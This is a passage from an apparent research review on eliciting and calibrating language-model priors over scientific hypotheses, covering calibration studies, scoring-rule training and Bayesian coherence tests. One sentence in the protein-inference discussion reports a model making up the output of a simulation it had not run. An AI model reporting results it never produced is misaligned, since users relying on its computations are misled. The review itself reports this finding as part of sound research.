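Riegler and colleagues conclude that the moderate priors were often too confident. They also conclude that the models were overconfident about which set was better, because all three assigned 60 or 65% to the moderate set on heart disease. But the weak set did better in only three of the six comparisons, and Gemini's poor average for heart disease comes mostly from one variable, sex, with a divergence of 18. It is safer to conclude that the priors' widths were unpredictable, sometimes too narrow and sometimes so wide that the prior contained almost no information. The priors didn't significantly improve predictions on either data set, as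 expected with plenty of data.

In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, Zou and Liu (2026) ran a stricter test on small samples, where priors matter most. They compared priors from Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with the best standard methods that start from zero effect. They also assembled data on New York house sales from May and June 2026, which neither model could have seen. With 20 sales to learn from, Gemini's prior reduced prediction error by 5.8%, but the benefit disappeared by 100 sales.

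On 18 further data sets chosen by a fixed rule, again with 20 data points, Gemini's priors clearly helped on six and made predictions more than 5% worse on four. The stated uncertainty was unreliable. The 95% intervals contained the true value anywhere from 10% to 100% of the time, depending on the problem. In one test, estimating the prior's width from the data while keeping the model's best guess reduced the harm from a bad guess to about a quarter of what it had been.

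Averaging 20 answers didn't improve accuracy either. The errors had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, paraphrased prompts and the two companies' models. Someone who treated the 20 answers as independent would divide the standard deviation by √20, or about 4.5, and become much more confident in the same error. The pattern was milder on BrainBench, where the models largely agreed with each other about which abstracts were hard (a correlation of 0.75) but hardly agreed with the experts (0.15).

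Much of the shared error arose because the models estimated how each feature relates to the outcome on its own, while the regression required its effect with the other features held fixed. Larger houses have more bathrooms, for example, so the number of bathrooms predicts price well even if an extra bathroom adds little to the price of a house of a given size. A prior for a causal theory could go wrong in the same way. If people with migraine often have low magnesium for reasons unrelated to the cause of migraine, a model that has learned the association could rate the claim that low magnesium causes migraine too highly.

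Neither study included a base model, so neither can show that tuning caused the poor widths. Base models would be hard to test this way because many can't reliably follow a request for a list of means and standard deviations.

### From experiments to general theories

BrainBench and F-ICL each resemble part of the problem of choosing between theories, but no test combines both parts. In BrainBench, the science is real and the model judges results it hasn't read. In F-ICL, the model judges between general rules, each of which makes predictions about many cases.

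Predicting results also doesn't reveal a prior over theories. The probability of a result is an average over theories:

P(result) = Σ P(result | T) × P(T)

Suppose one theory predicts an increase with probability 0.9 and a rival with probability 0.3. A model that gives them priors of 0.8 and 0.2 predicts an increase with probability 0.78. A model that gives them equal priors but puts the rival's probability of an increase at 0.66 also arrives at 0.78. BrainBench can't distinguish these models, although their prior odds differ by a factor of four. A base model's small lead could therefore come from a better prior, from a better estimate of what each theory implies, or from neither, if the model relies on patterns in how people write abstracts.

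The alternatives on BrainBench are also unusually easy to compare, because exactly one of the two abstracts is real and they share almost all their text. Rival theories may have little wording in common, and all of them may be false. BrainBench also treats whatever the journal printed as the right answer, so a finding that later fails to replicate still counts as correct.

Such a prior may penalize theories that would change a field the most. *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (2025) uses the perplexity of a paper's abstract to measure how surprising the paper is. Rewording an abstract changed its perplexity by less than half a standard deviation, so the measure seems to reflect more than word choice, at least for whole abstracts. Luo and colleagues note that a result a model confidently predicts may be incremental, while one that contradicts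 the model could be a breakthrough.

Surprising claims should have low priors, because most of them are false, but it matters how low. Suppose each experiment favours the bacterial theory of ulcers over the stress theory by a factor of 10. If the prior odds are 100 to 1 against the bacterial theory, two experiments make the two theories equally likely. If the odds are a million to 1 against, it takes six, and funders may have stopped supporting the work by then.

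## Can further training make a tuned model's probabilities usable?

If a tuned model ranks hypotheses fairly well but gives them the wrong probabilities, we can either rescale its output or train it further with a loss or reward that depends on the quality of its probabilities. Both methods require hypotheses with known outcomes, but only training can change which hypothesis the model ranks highest.

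### Rescaling the output

Changing the temperature largely corrected Anthropic's early RLHF models. Platt scaling, a common alternative for true-or-false claims, can also shift all the probabilities in one direction:

log[p′/(1 − p′)] = a × log[p/(1 − p)] + b

The factor a stretches or shrinks the log odds, as a temperature does, and b raises or lowers all of them by the same amount. With a = 1 and b = ln 4, all the odds quadruple, so probabilities of 10%, 20% and 50% become 31%, 50% and 80%. The user picks the a and b that give the lowest log loss on hypotheses with known outcomes. The order of the hypotheses stays the same as long as a is positive.

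### Fine-tuning on the right answers

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, took four tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and fine-tuned them on 3,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a medical exam set and a school science set. The loss in their calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT) is the log score, which is minus the log of the probability that the model gives to the letter of the correct answer. They also designed an explicit penalty on calibration error, but it made little difference to CFT, so they report results without it. CFT is therefore ordinary SFT on answer letters.

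The table gives the ECE on 2,000 held-out questions from the same three sets.

| Model | As tuned | After temperature scaling | After CFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 |

CFT also raised accuracy by 1 to 4 percentage points, but its advantage over temperature scaling is less consistent than the table suggests. On ARC-Challenge, a science test not used in the training, temperature scaling had the lower ECE for two of the four models. Temperature scaling also had the lower SCE for all four models on the original question sets. SCE measures calibration across every option, which is what a prior requires.

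The artificial task that He and colleagues taught LLaMA-7B had the opposite effect, perhaps because it was so easy that training rewarded near-certainty. The same kind of loss heavily penalizes near-certainty in a model that often gets exam questions wrong. The difficulty of the training questions probably matters as much as the formula for the loss.

Xiao and colleagues explain their results with a threshold: the highest accuracy that a perfectly calibrated model can reach with current methods. Models below the threshold are in the "calibratable regime", where they can be calibrated without losing accuracy. Models above it are in the "non-calibratable regime", where by definition some calibration error has to remain. Xiao and colleagues argue that most preference-trained models are below the threshold, which is why CFT could fix their calibration without reducing accuracy.

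Xiao and colleagues also trained the models on the question text as well as the answers. Accuracy rose by 17 to 23 points on the original sets but by only 2 to 8 on ARC-Challenge. Even with the explicit penalty on calibration error, three of the four models had an ECE of 0.09 to 0.10, and they conclude that these models had crossed the threshold. Nobody can calculate where the threshold lies. It isn't a mathematical limit, since a model that gets 83% of questions right would have an ECE of zero if it gave 83% to every answer it chose. The two regimes are better read as describing what this kind of fine-tuning tends to do.

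### Rewarding a stated probability

CFT works on answer letters. For a claim of any form, reinforcement learning can instead train the percentage that the model states. Let p be the stated probability, and let y be 1 if the claim turns out true and 0 if not. The Brier reward is

R = −(p − y)²

This reward is the Brier score with its sign reversed, so a model earns the most on average by stating its actual probability estimate. Suppose a fraction q of the claims that the model can't distinguish from one another are true. Stating a probability p = q for each then earns the highest average reward, and any other p lowers the average by (p − q)². If q is 70%, stating 70% earns −0.21 on average, stating 50% earns −0.25, and stating 100% earns −0.30.

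With this reward, the concentration of probability that makes preference training harmful is mostly harmless, because the few different outputs the model still gives to each question are numbers close to the right one. By the exponential-reward formula, the optimum multiplies the starting probability of stating each number p by exp(−(p − q)²/β). This factor is a bell curve centred on q with a standard deviation of √(β/2), or 0.05 at β = 0.005.

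The update rule can undermine a proper reward, though. In GRPO, an answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward for its group of samples. For example, a model might sample two forecasts, 70% and 100%, for an event with a 70% chance of happening.

| Outcome | Advantage of the 70% forecast | Advantage of the 100% forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Event happens (70% of cases) | −0.045 | +0.045 |
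| Event does not happen (30%) | +0.255 | −0.255 |
| Average | +0.045 | −0.045 |

The 70% forecast earns more reward on average because its large gain when the event doesn't happen outweighs its frequent small losses. But standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. In a group of two, this turns every advantage into +1 or −1. The average advantage is then −0.4 for the 70% forecast and +0.4 for the 100% forecast, so training pushes the model towards certainty even though the reward is proper.

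In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model with standard GRPO, and 39.3% of its forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the probability scale, with many at exactly 0 or 1. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards, the figure was 7.9%.

### Forecasts of world events

Three studies have trained models this way on news events, which resolve in large numbers and leave no doubt about the outcome. Turtel and colleagues (2025) used 10,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and 100,000 software-generated questions, and gave the model recent headlines with each one. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trained a larger model with the log score on 5,120 generated questions and tested it partly on human-written questions from the forecasting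 site Metaculus. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) compared five proper scoring rules on a single model. The last row of the table shows the version trained on the Brier reward.

| Starting model | Test questions | Brier score before and after | ECE before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 1,265 from Polymarket | 0.215 → 0.190 | 0.089 → 0.062 |
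| Qwen3-32B | 293 from Metaculus | 0.247 → 0.179 | 0.218 → 0.104 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 965 from news events | 0.186 → 0.165 | 0.110 → 0.057 |

Training improved the forecasts substantially. The trained 14-billion-parameter model, with its forecasts combined over seven samples, beat OpenAI's much larger o1, which had a Brier score of 0.202 and an ECE of 0.093. It still fell well short of market prices at the same moment, which scored 0.151 and 0.043. On the 965 news questions, 28.5% of the events happened, so always forecasting 28.5% would have given a Brier score of 0.204. The starting model improved on that by 0.018, and training on the Brier reward added another 0.021.

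All five scoring rules in the comparison give the best expected score to a forecaster who reports the probability they believe, but the models trained with them were not equally calibrated. ECE was lowest with the log score (0.043) and highest with a rule that concentrates its weight on probabilities near 50% (0.095). Brier training gave the best ranking, raising AUROC from 0.725 to 0.751. Turtel and colleagues ran each rule only once in the main comparison. When they repeated the log and Brier training with three random seeds, small differences in overall score depended on the seed, so the safest conclusion is that any of the five rules helps.

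All three studies started from tuned models, even where the papers label them differently. The "base model" in the Polymarket study had already been fine-tuned on 800,000 samples from DeepSeek-R1, and the "pretrained baseline" in *Future-as-Label* is Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode switched on. The results show that further training can improve a tuned model's stated probabilities, but not whether the improved model is better than a base model with no tuning. Most of the researchers work at Lightning Rod Labs, the company whose software generated many of the questions, so independent replication would be valuable.

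### Biological hypotheses

Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, applied the same idea to science. Their benchmark, EDB-Bio, has 96,000 training hypotheses and a further 6,000 for testing, divided equally among three fields:

- In the Tahoe data, a hypothesis states that a drug raises or lowers the activity of a gene in a particular line of cancer cells.
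- In the DepMap data, it states that a line of cancer cells needs a particular gene to grow.
- In the GWAS data (genome-wide association studies), it states that a genetic variant shifts a trait in a given direction.

For each hypothesis, the model receives up to 16 results from other experiments, some closely related and some irrelevant. It then gives the probability that one further experiment testing the hypothesis directly will support it. Half the hypotheses are true, so always answering 50% scores 0.25.

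Igoe and colleagues, most of them at Edison Scientific, further trained the already tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B and called the resulting versions Ibis0. They trained one version to state a percentage, using the Brier reward. For another, the classifier, they replaced the output layer with one that produces a single number and trained the model with the log score. The calibration error in the table is a variant of the ECE that does not sort forecasts into groups.

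| Model | Brier score | AUROC | Calibration error | Brier score after Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, reasoning | 0.297 | 0.704 | 0.270 | 0.215 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 0.737 | 0.260 | 0.206 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.752 | 0.239 | 0.200 |
| Ibis0, stated percentage | 0.193 | 0.773 | 0.032 | 0.192 |
| Ibis0, classifier | 0.177 | 0.820 | 0.066 | 0.171 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 usually rank a true hypothesis above a false one, but their Brier scores are worse than the score for always answering 50%, except for Claude Opus 5 on GWAS (0.202). A third version of Ibis0, which reasons before it answers, did slightly worse than the version that answers immediately.

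Platt scaling removes most of the two frontier models' deficit without changing how they rank the hypotheses. After rescaling, GPT-5.6 Sol was about as well calibrated as the classifier, Ibis0, but Ibis0 kept its lead in Brier score because it ranks the hypotheses better. Igoe and colleagues fitted the scaling separately in each field, on half the test hypotheses at a time, so this result assumes that known outcomes are available from the same field.

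#### What "underconfident" means here

Igoe and colleagues call the untrained models underconfident because hypotheses came true more often than the models' probabilities implied. Underconfidence in this sense is different from hedging, because a model that gives 10% to hypotheses of which 40% are true is too confident that they are false.

The low probabilities may partly reflect how often such hypotheses are true outside the benchmark. Only about 9% of the measurements in the Tahoe data show a significant effect, and 9.7% of the pairs of genes and cell lines in DepMap are dependencies. The benchmark raises both rates to 50%. If the evidence favours a hypothesis by a factor of 5, a model that starts from a prior of 1 in 11 (odds of 1 to 10) should answer 33%, while one that starts from 50% should answer 83%. Telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration only modestly and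 made their ranking worse, so the base rates are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The same arithmetic shows that the trained models' probabilities can be wrong when the share of true hypotheses changes. Training fitted Ibis0's probabilities to a setting where half of all hypotheses are true. If a biologist used it where one in eleven is true, an answer of 80% (odds of 4 to 1) should be corrected to odds of 4 to 10, or 29%.

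#### A field left out of training

Igoe and colleagues trained the classifier on two of the fields and tested it on the third to see what carries over to a new field.

| Field left out | Brier score of Qwen3, no reasoning | Trained on the other two fields | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tahoe | 0.363 | 0.254 | 0.206 |
| DepMap | 0.286 | 0.234 | 0.171 |
| GWAS | 0.351 | 0.299 | 0.154 |

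One part of the Brier score measures calibration. Another, called resolution, measures how much the share of true hypotheses differs between groups with different forecasts. Training on the other two fields produced 58 to 86% of the full improvement in calibration. For resolution, it produced 10% of the full improvement on Tahoe, about zero on DepMap and −7% on GWAS. The model had learned to scale its probabilities better, but had learned almost nothing about which hypotheses in the new field were true.

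Even the transfer of calibration may be largely due to the benchmark's design. Igoe and colleagues note that all three fields have the same 50:50 balance, so a model that learned only this balance would also become better calibrated in the third field. After the improvement, the transferred classifier clearly beat a constant prediction of 50% only on DepMap.

A simple baseline raises a further doubt about how much biology the scores reflect. Igoe and colleagues trained a set of decision trees on the Tahoe statistics alone, without the names of any genes, drugs or cell lines. The trees' Brier score was 0.221, about the same as those of the rescaled GPT-5.6 Sol (0.219) and Claude Opus 5 (0.223), and not much worse than the classifier's (0.206). Much of the skill on Tahoe seems to come from reading the numbers in the evidence. That skill is useful for updating, but a prior has to be set before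 the evidence is available.

#### With no evidence shown

The study's closest measure of a prior comes from 256 test hypotheses per field that the models also judged without evidence. Igoe and colleagues report the average probability given to the correct verdict, which is 0.5 for a model that always says 50%. On DepMap, the classifier scored near 0.5 without evidence, so its probabilities gave almost no information about whether a cell line needs a gene. Seeing 16 results raised the score by 0.18.

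On GWAS it started at 0.73, and the evidence added only 0.05. Igoe and colleagues attribute the high starting score to variants that people tend to inherit together. Such variants show nearly the same associations, so the training data contained hypotheses very similar to the test ones, and the score may not reflect a good prior. The actual results for 53% of the GWAS test hypotheses also appeared as evidence somewhere in training. Removing these hypotheses barely changed the main scores, but that check used prompts that included evidence, where memory matters less.

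The average probability of the correct verdict is also a poor measure for this purpose. It equals one minus the absolute error, which is an improper scoring rule, so a model can raise it by giving probabilities that are too extreme. Training also never included prompts with fewer than two results. EDB-Bio strongly supports the claim that training improves probabilities after some evidence is in, but it is very weak evidence about priors.

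#### Updating and choosing experiments

If the model is also to do the updating, each piece of evidence must move its probabilities by the right amount. Igoe and colleagues measured each update in decibans and compared it with the change in how often the hypotheses were true. Updates of the right size would give a slope of 1. Qwen3 without reasoning had a slope of 0.13, so its updates were about eight times too large. The version of Ibis0 that states a percentage had a slope of 0.89. The classifier had the best Brier score but a slope of only 0.41, so its updates were more than twice as large as they should have been.

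They also used the classifier to choose which experiment to look at next. For each candidate, a second model wrote one hypothetical result in favour and one against, and the classifier calculated how much each would reduce its uncertainty. The first experiment chosen this way yielded 0.155 bits of information, compared with 0.062 for the best model that was asked to name an experiment. The classifier also measured how much information each experiment yielded, which favours its own choices. Its lead over Claude Opus 5 was slight when measured by the probability given to the true conclusion.

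### Does the objective matter more than the stage?

Several of these results suggest that the name of a training stage does not reliably predict its effect on calibration. Reinforcement learning on approved answers concentrates probability on one favoured answer, while reinforcement learning on a proper score made stated probabilities more accurate. SFT on Alpaca damaged calibration, and SFT on exam answers restored it. In GRPO, including or omitting a single division step determined whether the model forecast fairly cautiously or kept answering 0 or 1.

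The training objective alone doesn't determine whether a model's probabilities are usable. Forecasters trained with five scoring rules that share the same ideal answer ended up unequally calibrated, and training on two fields of biology was almost no help in ranking hypotheses in a third. The outcomes used for training seem to matter at least as much as the scoring rule. Earlier training stages could also matter if they remove knowledge that later training can't restore. None of these studies tested this by giving the base and tuned versions of one model the same training on a proper scoring rule and comparing the results.

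Training with a proper scoring rule also improves only the probabilities being scored. Rewarding a model for the probability it assigns to a supplied hypothesis does not train it to generate other hypotheses. The model could assign a sensible probability to the bacterial theory of ulcers when asked about it and still name only stress when asked what causes ulcers.

### Theories without outcomes

All these methods require a known outcome y, and an unsettled theory doesn't have one. Replacing the outcome with expert opinion would not help. If y is 1 when a randomly chosen expert accepts the theory, the average Brier reward is highest when the model's probability equals the share of experts who accept it. In 1980 this would have trained a model to give the bacterial theory a probability close to zero, in line with the literature at the time.

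Current models have already read how long-settled scientific theories turned out. Asking a 2026 model to judge the bacterial theory from the standpoint of 1980 would mainly reward it for remembering the answer. For the same reason, *Future-as-Label* used only events that resolved after the model's knowledge cutoff, and the Polymarket study showed each question only once, because a second pass led to severe overfitting. Pretraining a new model only on old text would keep it from knowing the outcomes, but would be very expensive. The theories settled since a recent model's cutoff are probably too few to train on, because theories can take years to settle. The bacterial theory took about a decade to win general acceptance, while the news questions in the comparison of scoring rules resolved within 7 to 90 days.

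One could instead train on the individual experiments that a theory makes predictions about, roughly as EDB-Bio does. A model trained this way might supply better likelihoods, since it could estimate how probable a result would be if the theory were true. The prior over theories would still have to come from elsewhere, because a forecast of a result combines the prior with the likelihoods.

The remaining option is to train the model on questions with known outcomes and hope that its calibration carries over to theories. This requires knowing roughly what share of such theories are true, because that share affects even comparisons between rival theories. Suppose a model trained on equal numbers of true and false claims gives one theory 80% and another 50%, so the first looks 1.6 times as probable. If only one in eleven theories of this kind is true, the corrected probabilities are 29% and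 9%, and the first is 3.1 times as probable.

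## What must probabilities over theories satisfy besides calibration?

Two forecasters can be perfectly calibrated on the same questions and still disagree about every one of them. Suppose half of 100 hypotheses about the causes of disease are true. One forecaster relies on laboratory results and assigns a probability of 80% to 50 of the hypotheses and 20% to the other 50. A second relies on patient surveys and assigns 70% to 50 of them and 30% to the rest. The table shows how many hypotheses are true for each pair of forecasts.

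| | Surveys: 70% | Surveys: 30% | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory: 80% | 25 of 25 | 15 of 25 | 40 of 50 |
| Laboratory: 20% | 10 of 25 | 0 of 25 | 10 of 50 |
| All | 35 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 50 of 100 |

Every forecast matches its observed frequency. Yet for the 25 hypotheses in the top right cell, one forecaster gives odds of 4 to 1 in favour and the other gives 7 to 3 against, a difference of a factor of about nine. A user can't decide which odds to take as the prior from calibration alone. The laboratory forecaster has the better Brier score, 0.16 against 0.21, but that score is also an average over this set of hypotheses. The other forecaster could score better in a field where laboratory results are misleading.

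A fundamental theory doesn't belong to any agreed set of questions. One physicist might class a new theory of gravity with all the attempts to replace general relativity, none of which has succeeded. Another might class it with theories that unify two branches of physics, as Maxwell's did for electricity and magnetism, which have a better record. A forecaster calibrated on the first set could give the new theory a very different probability from one calibrated on the second. The theory will also be settled at most once, and a single outcome can't show whether 5% or 30% was the right probability.

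Besides calibration, the requirements on a prior come mostly from probability theory. Researchers can test several of them without knowing which theories are true, which makes them especially useful for unsettled theories.

### Probabilities that add up to one

Suppose a model gives 50% to stress as the main cause of ulcers, 40% to a bacterium and 40% to everything else. Exactly one of the three must be true, so the probabilities should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.3, which makes them incoherent. Someone who treated them as fair prices would pay 1.30 for three bets, of which exactly one pays out 1, and lose 0.30 whichever cause is real. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. The excess also makes the probabilities less accurate, since subtracting 0.1 from each lowers the sum of squared errors by 0.03 whichever cause is real. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability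 Judgments in Large Language Models*, cite a general theorem that for any incoherent set of probabilities there is a coherent set that is more accurate.

Zhu and Griffiths asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of LLaMA-2 about 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England, and about combinations of the two. For any events A and B,

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0

The models' answers departed from zero in much the same pattern as people's do. Larger models came closer to zero, but none was fully coherent. One explanation is that each answer is pulled towards 50%. In a model from psychology that Zhu and Griffiths favour, a judge with an underlying probability θ draws on N remembered or imagined cases, and the average answer is

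(Nθ + β) / (N + 2β)

where β is the strength of the pull. With N = 8 and β = 1, three exclusive theories with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% would get 50%, 34% and 26%, which add up to 1.1. Ten exclusive theories would add up to 1.8. If this explanation is right, asking about theories one at a time becomes less reliable as the number of rivals grows.

Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, found a much larger excess. They drew 16 answers to each of 1,500 SimpleQA questions from a Qwen reasoning model with 30 billion parameters, then had the model rate each answer separately. The summed probabilities of the distinct answers to a question differed from 1 by an average of 5.1 with stated percentages and 4.1 with P(True), because the model rated nearly every answer as almost certain. Sampled frequencies always pass this test because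 they add up to 1 by construction.

How often a model's answers allow a Dutch book depends heavily on whether related questions share a conversation. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested three tuned models on sets of related forecasts about politics, economics and entertainment. When each question had its own conversation, the answers allowed a Dutch book in more than half of the sets for almost every combination of model and rule. When all the related questions were in one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

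Filbry and colleagues conclude that answers from a single conversation can be treated as a probability distribution. But *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) points out that a model shown all the candidates together can make its probabilities sum to 1 by simple arithmetic. Putting all the rival theories in one prompt therefore produces a usable distribution, but the correct total isn't evidence that the individual probabilities are sensible.

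These studies provide little evidence about base models. Neither Zhu and Griffiths nor Filbry and colleagues compared base and tuned versions of the same model. Matta and colleagues report that RLHF improved a group of measures covering calibration and discrimination but did not restore coherence.

Pretraining alone doesn't guarantee coherence either. By the chain rule, a text has the same probability whatever order its tokens are predicted in. *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) repeated, with stricter controls, the earlier comparison of GPT-2 models trained on forward and reversed neuroscience papers, and added models trained on shuffled text. The forward models gave new text a slightly higher probability than the reversed models did, and the shuffled models gave it a much lower one. Next-token training on the same data can therefore produce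 different probabilities for the same text, though the experiment doesn't test whether one model is consistent with itself, because each order needs its own model.

### A theory and its consequences

A theory can't be more probable than anything it implies. If a spiral bacterium causes most ulcers, then some infection causes most ulcers, so the second claim must be at least as probable as the first. People often break this rule when the more detailed claim sounds more convincing. String likelihoods from a language model can break it too, because the model may give a familiar wording of a theory a higher probability than an unusual wording of its consequence.

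Matta and colleagues tested the rule with two-step questions, such as where a certain novel's author was born. Answering the whole question should be at least as hard as answering the second step after being told who the author is. But when confidence was measured by sampled frequency, the Qwen model was more confident about the whole question than about the second step in 31% of cases. When the model stated its confidence as a percentage, this happened in only 4.9% of cases, mainly because nearly all the percentages were close to 100%.

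The 31% probably overstates the incoherence. Each frequency came from at most 16 samples, so if the true share were 80% for both questions, one estimate would exceed the other about 41% of the time by chance. A coherent model could also fail the test if it favoured the wrong author, since it might put a high probability on one birthplace for that author and spread its probability across several for the right author.

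Most theories make their consequences likely rather than certain. By the law of total probability, the probability of a result must then equal the sum used earlier for BrainBench, in which each theory's probability is multiplied by the probability of the result if that theory is true. Suppose a model assigns the bacterial theory 20%, and gives an antibiotic trial a 90% chance of success if the theory is true and 10% if it is false. Its overall probability of success must be 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 26%. LawZero's planned training for the Scientist AI penalises inconsistencies of this kind.

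*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested whether current models already obey this law without such training. Seven tuned models received short records, such as a news source's past accuracy or a fault inspection log. In separate conversations, they gave the overall probability and each probability used in the sum. The overall probability they gave differed from the sum by 1.5 percentage points on average for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. The gaps were close to zero for synthetic problems that stated every number. They were largest when the evidence was verbal and the claim combined several linked parts, as many scientific theories do. On those items, the average gap for Claude Haiku 5.5 was large enough to turn 50% into 69%.

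Some of the gaps were only noise. When Potash reworded the questions, GLM 5.3's gaps mostly scattered around zero, so averaging several answers would reduce them. Gemini 3.8 Flash's gaps persisted across wordings, so averaging would not remove them.

Within every model, larger gaps went with larger errors (rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62). Part of this is automatic, because two conflicting answers to the same question can't both be right. Still, users can treat a large gap as a warning even when nobody yet knows whether the theory is true. A small gap is less informative, because a model's answers can be consistent with each other and still be wrong.

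### No negligible share for a live theory

A model could give a serious theory a probability of one in a billion and still satisfy all the rules so far. The lower a theory's prior, the stronger the evidence needed to make it credible. In the earlier three-theory example, preference training cut theory C's probability from 0.20 to 0.0025. To reach even odds against all its rivals combined, C needs evidence with a Bayes factor equal to the prior odds against it. The table also gives each factor in decibans (ten times its base-10 logarithm), which can be added across independent experiments.

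| Prior for theory C | Odds against it | Bayes factor needed | Decibans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 4 to 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.0025 | 399 to 1 | about 400 | 26 |

The difference of 20 decibans is a factor of 100. If each experiment favours C by a factor of 4, C needs one experiment from the first prior and five from the second. With the weaker penalty in the same example, C's prior is about 10⁻²², so it would need about 220 decibans, or 37 such experiments. If the raters only preferred the wording of the rival theories, all this extra evidence is needed just to offset that preference.

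Low priors do help guard against false theories that fit the data by luck. If a theory is false, the chance that the data will favour it by a factor of k or more is at most 1/k. A false theory with a prior of 0.20 therefore has at most a one in four chance of reaching even odds, while one with a prior of 0.0025 has at most about a one in 400 chance. Small probabilities are also unavoidable when there are many candidates, because a thousand mutually exclusive theories can't average more than 0.1% each. Small priors are harmful when they are a side effect of training rather than a reflection of the evidence or the number of rival theories.

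None of these studies directly measured how often a model gives too little probability to a theory that could still be true. But Filbry and colleagues scored models' belief updates by the KL divergence from the exact posterior to the model's, which heavily penalises a model for ruling out a hypothesis that the evidence still allows. They raised every probability below one in a million to that level, because a zero could have made the divergence infinite.

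### Beliefs that move as Bayes' rule says

A Bayesian can't expect their own opinion to move in a particular direction. Suppose someone starts with every possible bias of a coin equally likely, then sees two heads and a tail. Their probability of heads on the next flip is 60%. After another head it would rise to 4/6, and after a tail it would fall to 3/6. The average is

0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6

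so the expected change is zero. If a head would instead raise the probability to 80%, the average would be 68%, and the person could become more confident just by imagining future flips.

In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested this requirement, called the martingale property. They showed models a series of coin flips, had each model generate further flips, and checked whether its predictions drifted. After 50 real flips, most models satisfied the property over 25 generated flips, but violations were more common over 100. They also found violations with normally distributed numbers and with invented medical records. A drug company that used a model to fill in the second half of a trial would therefore risk adding evidence that nobody had collected.

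In the coin experiments, GPT-3.5 did worse than the largest GPT-3 model, and Falck and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may have made the model less Bayesian. The evidence for this is thin because it comes mainly from one pair of models, whose training may have differed in other ways. GPT-3.5 was also the only model without a clear violation in the main test on normally distributed numbers. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) adds that sample-based tests make it hard to separate a model's actual predictions from sampling artefacts.

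A model can also pass the martingale test without being able to learn. For example, a model that predicts heads with 50% probability after any sequence of flips passes perfectly, because it acts like a coherent Bayesian who is certain that the coin is fair.

#### Coin flips before and after tuning

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, compared base and instruction-tuned models. They computed the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" from the models' token probabilities, averaging over 50 prompts. Every model started with a bias towards heads. When the prompt stated how often the coin landed on heads, the base models largely ignored the stated rate and still assigned heads a probability of about 60 to 80%. The tuned models did somewhat better, especially when the stated rate was 0% or 100%.

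Actual flips in the prompt had more influence. Three examples improved the predictions considerably, though even 100 did not fully correct them. Gupta and colleagues then fitted a version of Bayes' rule that gives older flips less weight by multiplying the counts of past heads and tails by a factor γ before each new flip. An ideal Bayesian who knows that the coin never changes has γ = 1. For smaller values, the total weight of all the flips can't exceed 1/(1 − γ). The last two columns show this limit.

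| Model | γ, base | γ, tuned | Flips' worth of memory, base | Flips' worth of memory, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.49 | 0.31 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.47 | 8.4 | 1.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 0.91 | 3.2 | 11.2 |

After tuning, two models discounted older flips faster and the third discounted them more slowly. Gupta and colleagues describe the updates as broadly Bayesian and attribute most of the error to poor priors, but this seems generous for a model that in effect uses only the last two flips. Some discounting was reasonable, because the coin switched from 75% heads to 25% halfway through, and a Bayesian who thought the coin might change would also give recent flips more weight. The study tested only three pairs of small models, so it doesn't establish that tuning generally makes updating worse.

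#### Larger models and written reasoning

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that, across five model families, larger and more capable models update more consistently with Bayes' theorem. The measure is the correlation between expected and observed updates. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so a model whose updates were all eight times too large could still score perfectly.

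Filbry and colleagues compared models' posteriors with exact ones in an invented world of eight protein classes. The prompt contained the prior, the probability of every measurement for each class, and the results so far. All five tuned models soon strayed far from the correct posterior without written reasoning, but three of them came close to it with reasoning. When the likelihoods had no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes made up the output of a simulation it had not run, but it did well once it could run Python code.

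This is good evidence that a current reasoning model can apply Bayes' rule when the prompt supplies the inputs. F-ICL, where models often lost correct answers as examples accumulated, didn't describe its prior or its machine. The protein test included no base models, and it doesn't measure a model's own prior because the researchers supplied one.

### Does enough evidence correct any prior?

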